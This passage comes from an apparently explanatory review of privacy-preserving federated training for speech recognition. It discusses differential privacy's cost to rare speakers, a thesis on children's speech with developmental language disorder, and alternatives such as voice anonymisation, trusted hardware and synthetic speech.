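Pelikan and colleagues call 7 million users realistic even for languages with medium or low resources. Iceland has about 400,000 people, and most of the world's languages have fewer speakers than that. Users would also need phones from the same company and would have to agree to take part. A company could reach the required total by training one model on many languages, but differential privacy would still limit what the model learns from a small group. Only one of Luque and colleagues' 316 clients speaks Polish. User-level differential privacy requires the model to be nearly the same with or without that person, so it can learn very little Polish from them.

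The same applies to any speech that few participants share, such as a rare accent or a speech disorder. The traits of people who speak this way also leaked most easily from updates. Differential privacy protects these speakers by limiting how much the model can adapt to them, although they need that adaptation most.

Lin (2026) tried private training on children's speech in a master's thesis at the University at Buffalo, *Privacy-Enhancing Federated Child Speech Recognition Using Machine Learning*. The recordings were of 377 children telling stories. Of these children, 77 had developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with learning and using language. Lin divided the recordings between two simulated clinics and fine-tuned a version of Whisper with 244 million weights.

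| Model | WER | WER after personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper before fine-tuning | 45.4% | Not reported |
| Central training | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| Federated training | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| Federated training with noise | 21.3% | 11.1% |

Noise more than doubled the error rate. Personalisation, which let each clinic look up similar moments in its own stored recordings, recovered much of the loss. It also lowered the error rate of the models without noise from 9.1% to 7.7%, so the fair comparison for the personalised models with noise, at 11.1%, is 7.7% rather than the 9.1% that Lin uses.

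Lin's privacy guarantee is weaker than the reported epsilon of 4.9 suggests. Lin calculated that figure for four rounds, but the final model trained for six, with more steps in each. The guarantee also covers single audio segments rather than whole children, and each child in the training data contributed about 14 segments on average. If the same rule for groups applies, the epsilon for a whole child is about 70, too large to be a meaningful guarantee. With only two clients, the noise needed to protect each client as a whole would have overwhelmed the signal, and Lin leaves client-level protection for larger studies.

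Noise also distorted a clinical measurement. In the correct transcripts, children with the disorder used 29.3 words per utterance and the others used 35.2. At the weaker of two noise levels, the recogniser inserted repeated "and"s at random, and the difference disappeared (36.3 against 36.0). At the stronger level, it returned (30.4 against 36.0). A marker that disappears at one noise level and returns at a higher one is not reliable enough for a diagnosis, and the difference in the correct transcripts was only borderline significant (p = 0.066), although Lin concludes that the measurement survives private training.

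### Anonymised voices, trusted hardware and synthetic speech

A phone could replace the speaker's voice before training, so that an attack on the update would recover someone else's. Dong and colleagues suggest this based on their test with synthetic speech, but they changed only the recordings used to query the finished models and did not train a model on anonymised speech. Rahman and colleagues found that existing tools vary widely in how well they hide even a speaker's sex. Anonymisation also leaves the words in the update, where the transcript attack could find them, and it may remove the accents and unusual voices that make speech from real phones worth training on.

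Trusted hardware, which Google now uses for its keyboard models, deals with the malicious server more directly, because the program that processes the encrypted data can add the noise before anyone sees a result. For speech, it would also mean that the phone doesn't have to train a model with 250 million weights and upload 1 GB at a time. It would not reduce the number of users needed, because the finished model requires the same noise wherever the training happens. However, the recordings leave the device, so a breach would expose them, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware.

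Training on synthetic speech would avoid using users' recordings. Bae and colleagues say it doesn't yet match real user data, because synthesisers struggle to reproduce personal speech patterns, varied rooms and the sound of different microphones. It could still supply the carefully transcribed speech that a server needs between rounds. Bae and colleagues also say synthetic data raises few privacy concerns, but the risk depends on the synthesiser's training data. A company that fine-tuned a synthesiser on its customers' voices to make the speech more realistic would be vulnerable to the attack of Cai and colleagues, which could often reveal whose voices it had used.
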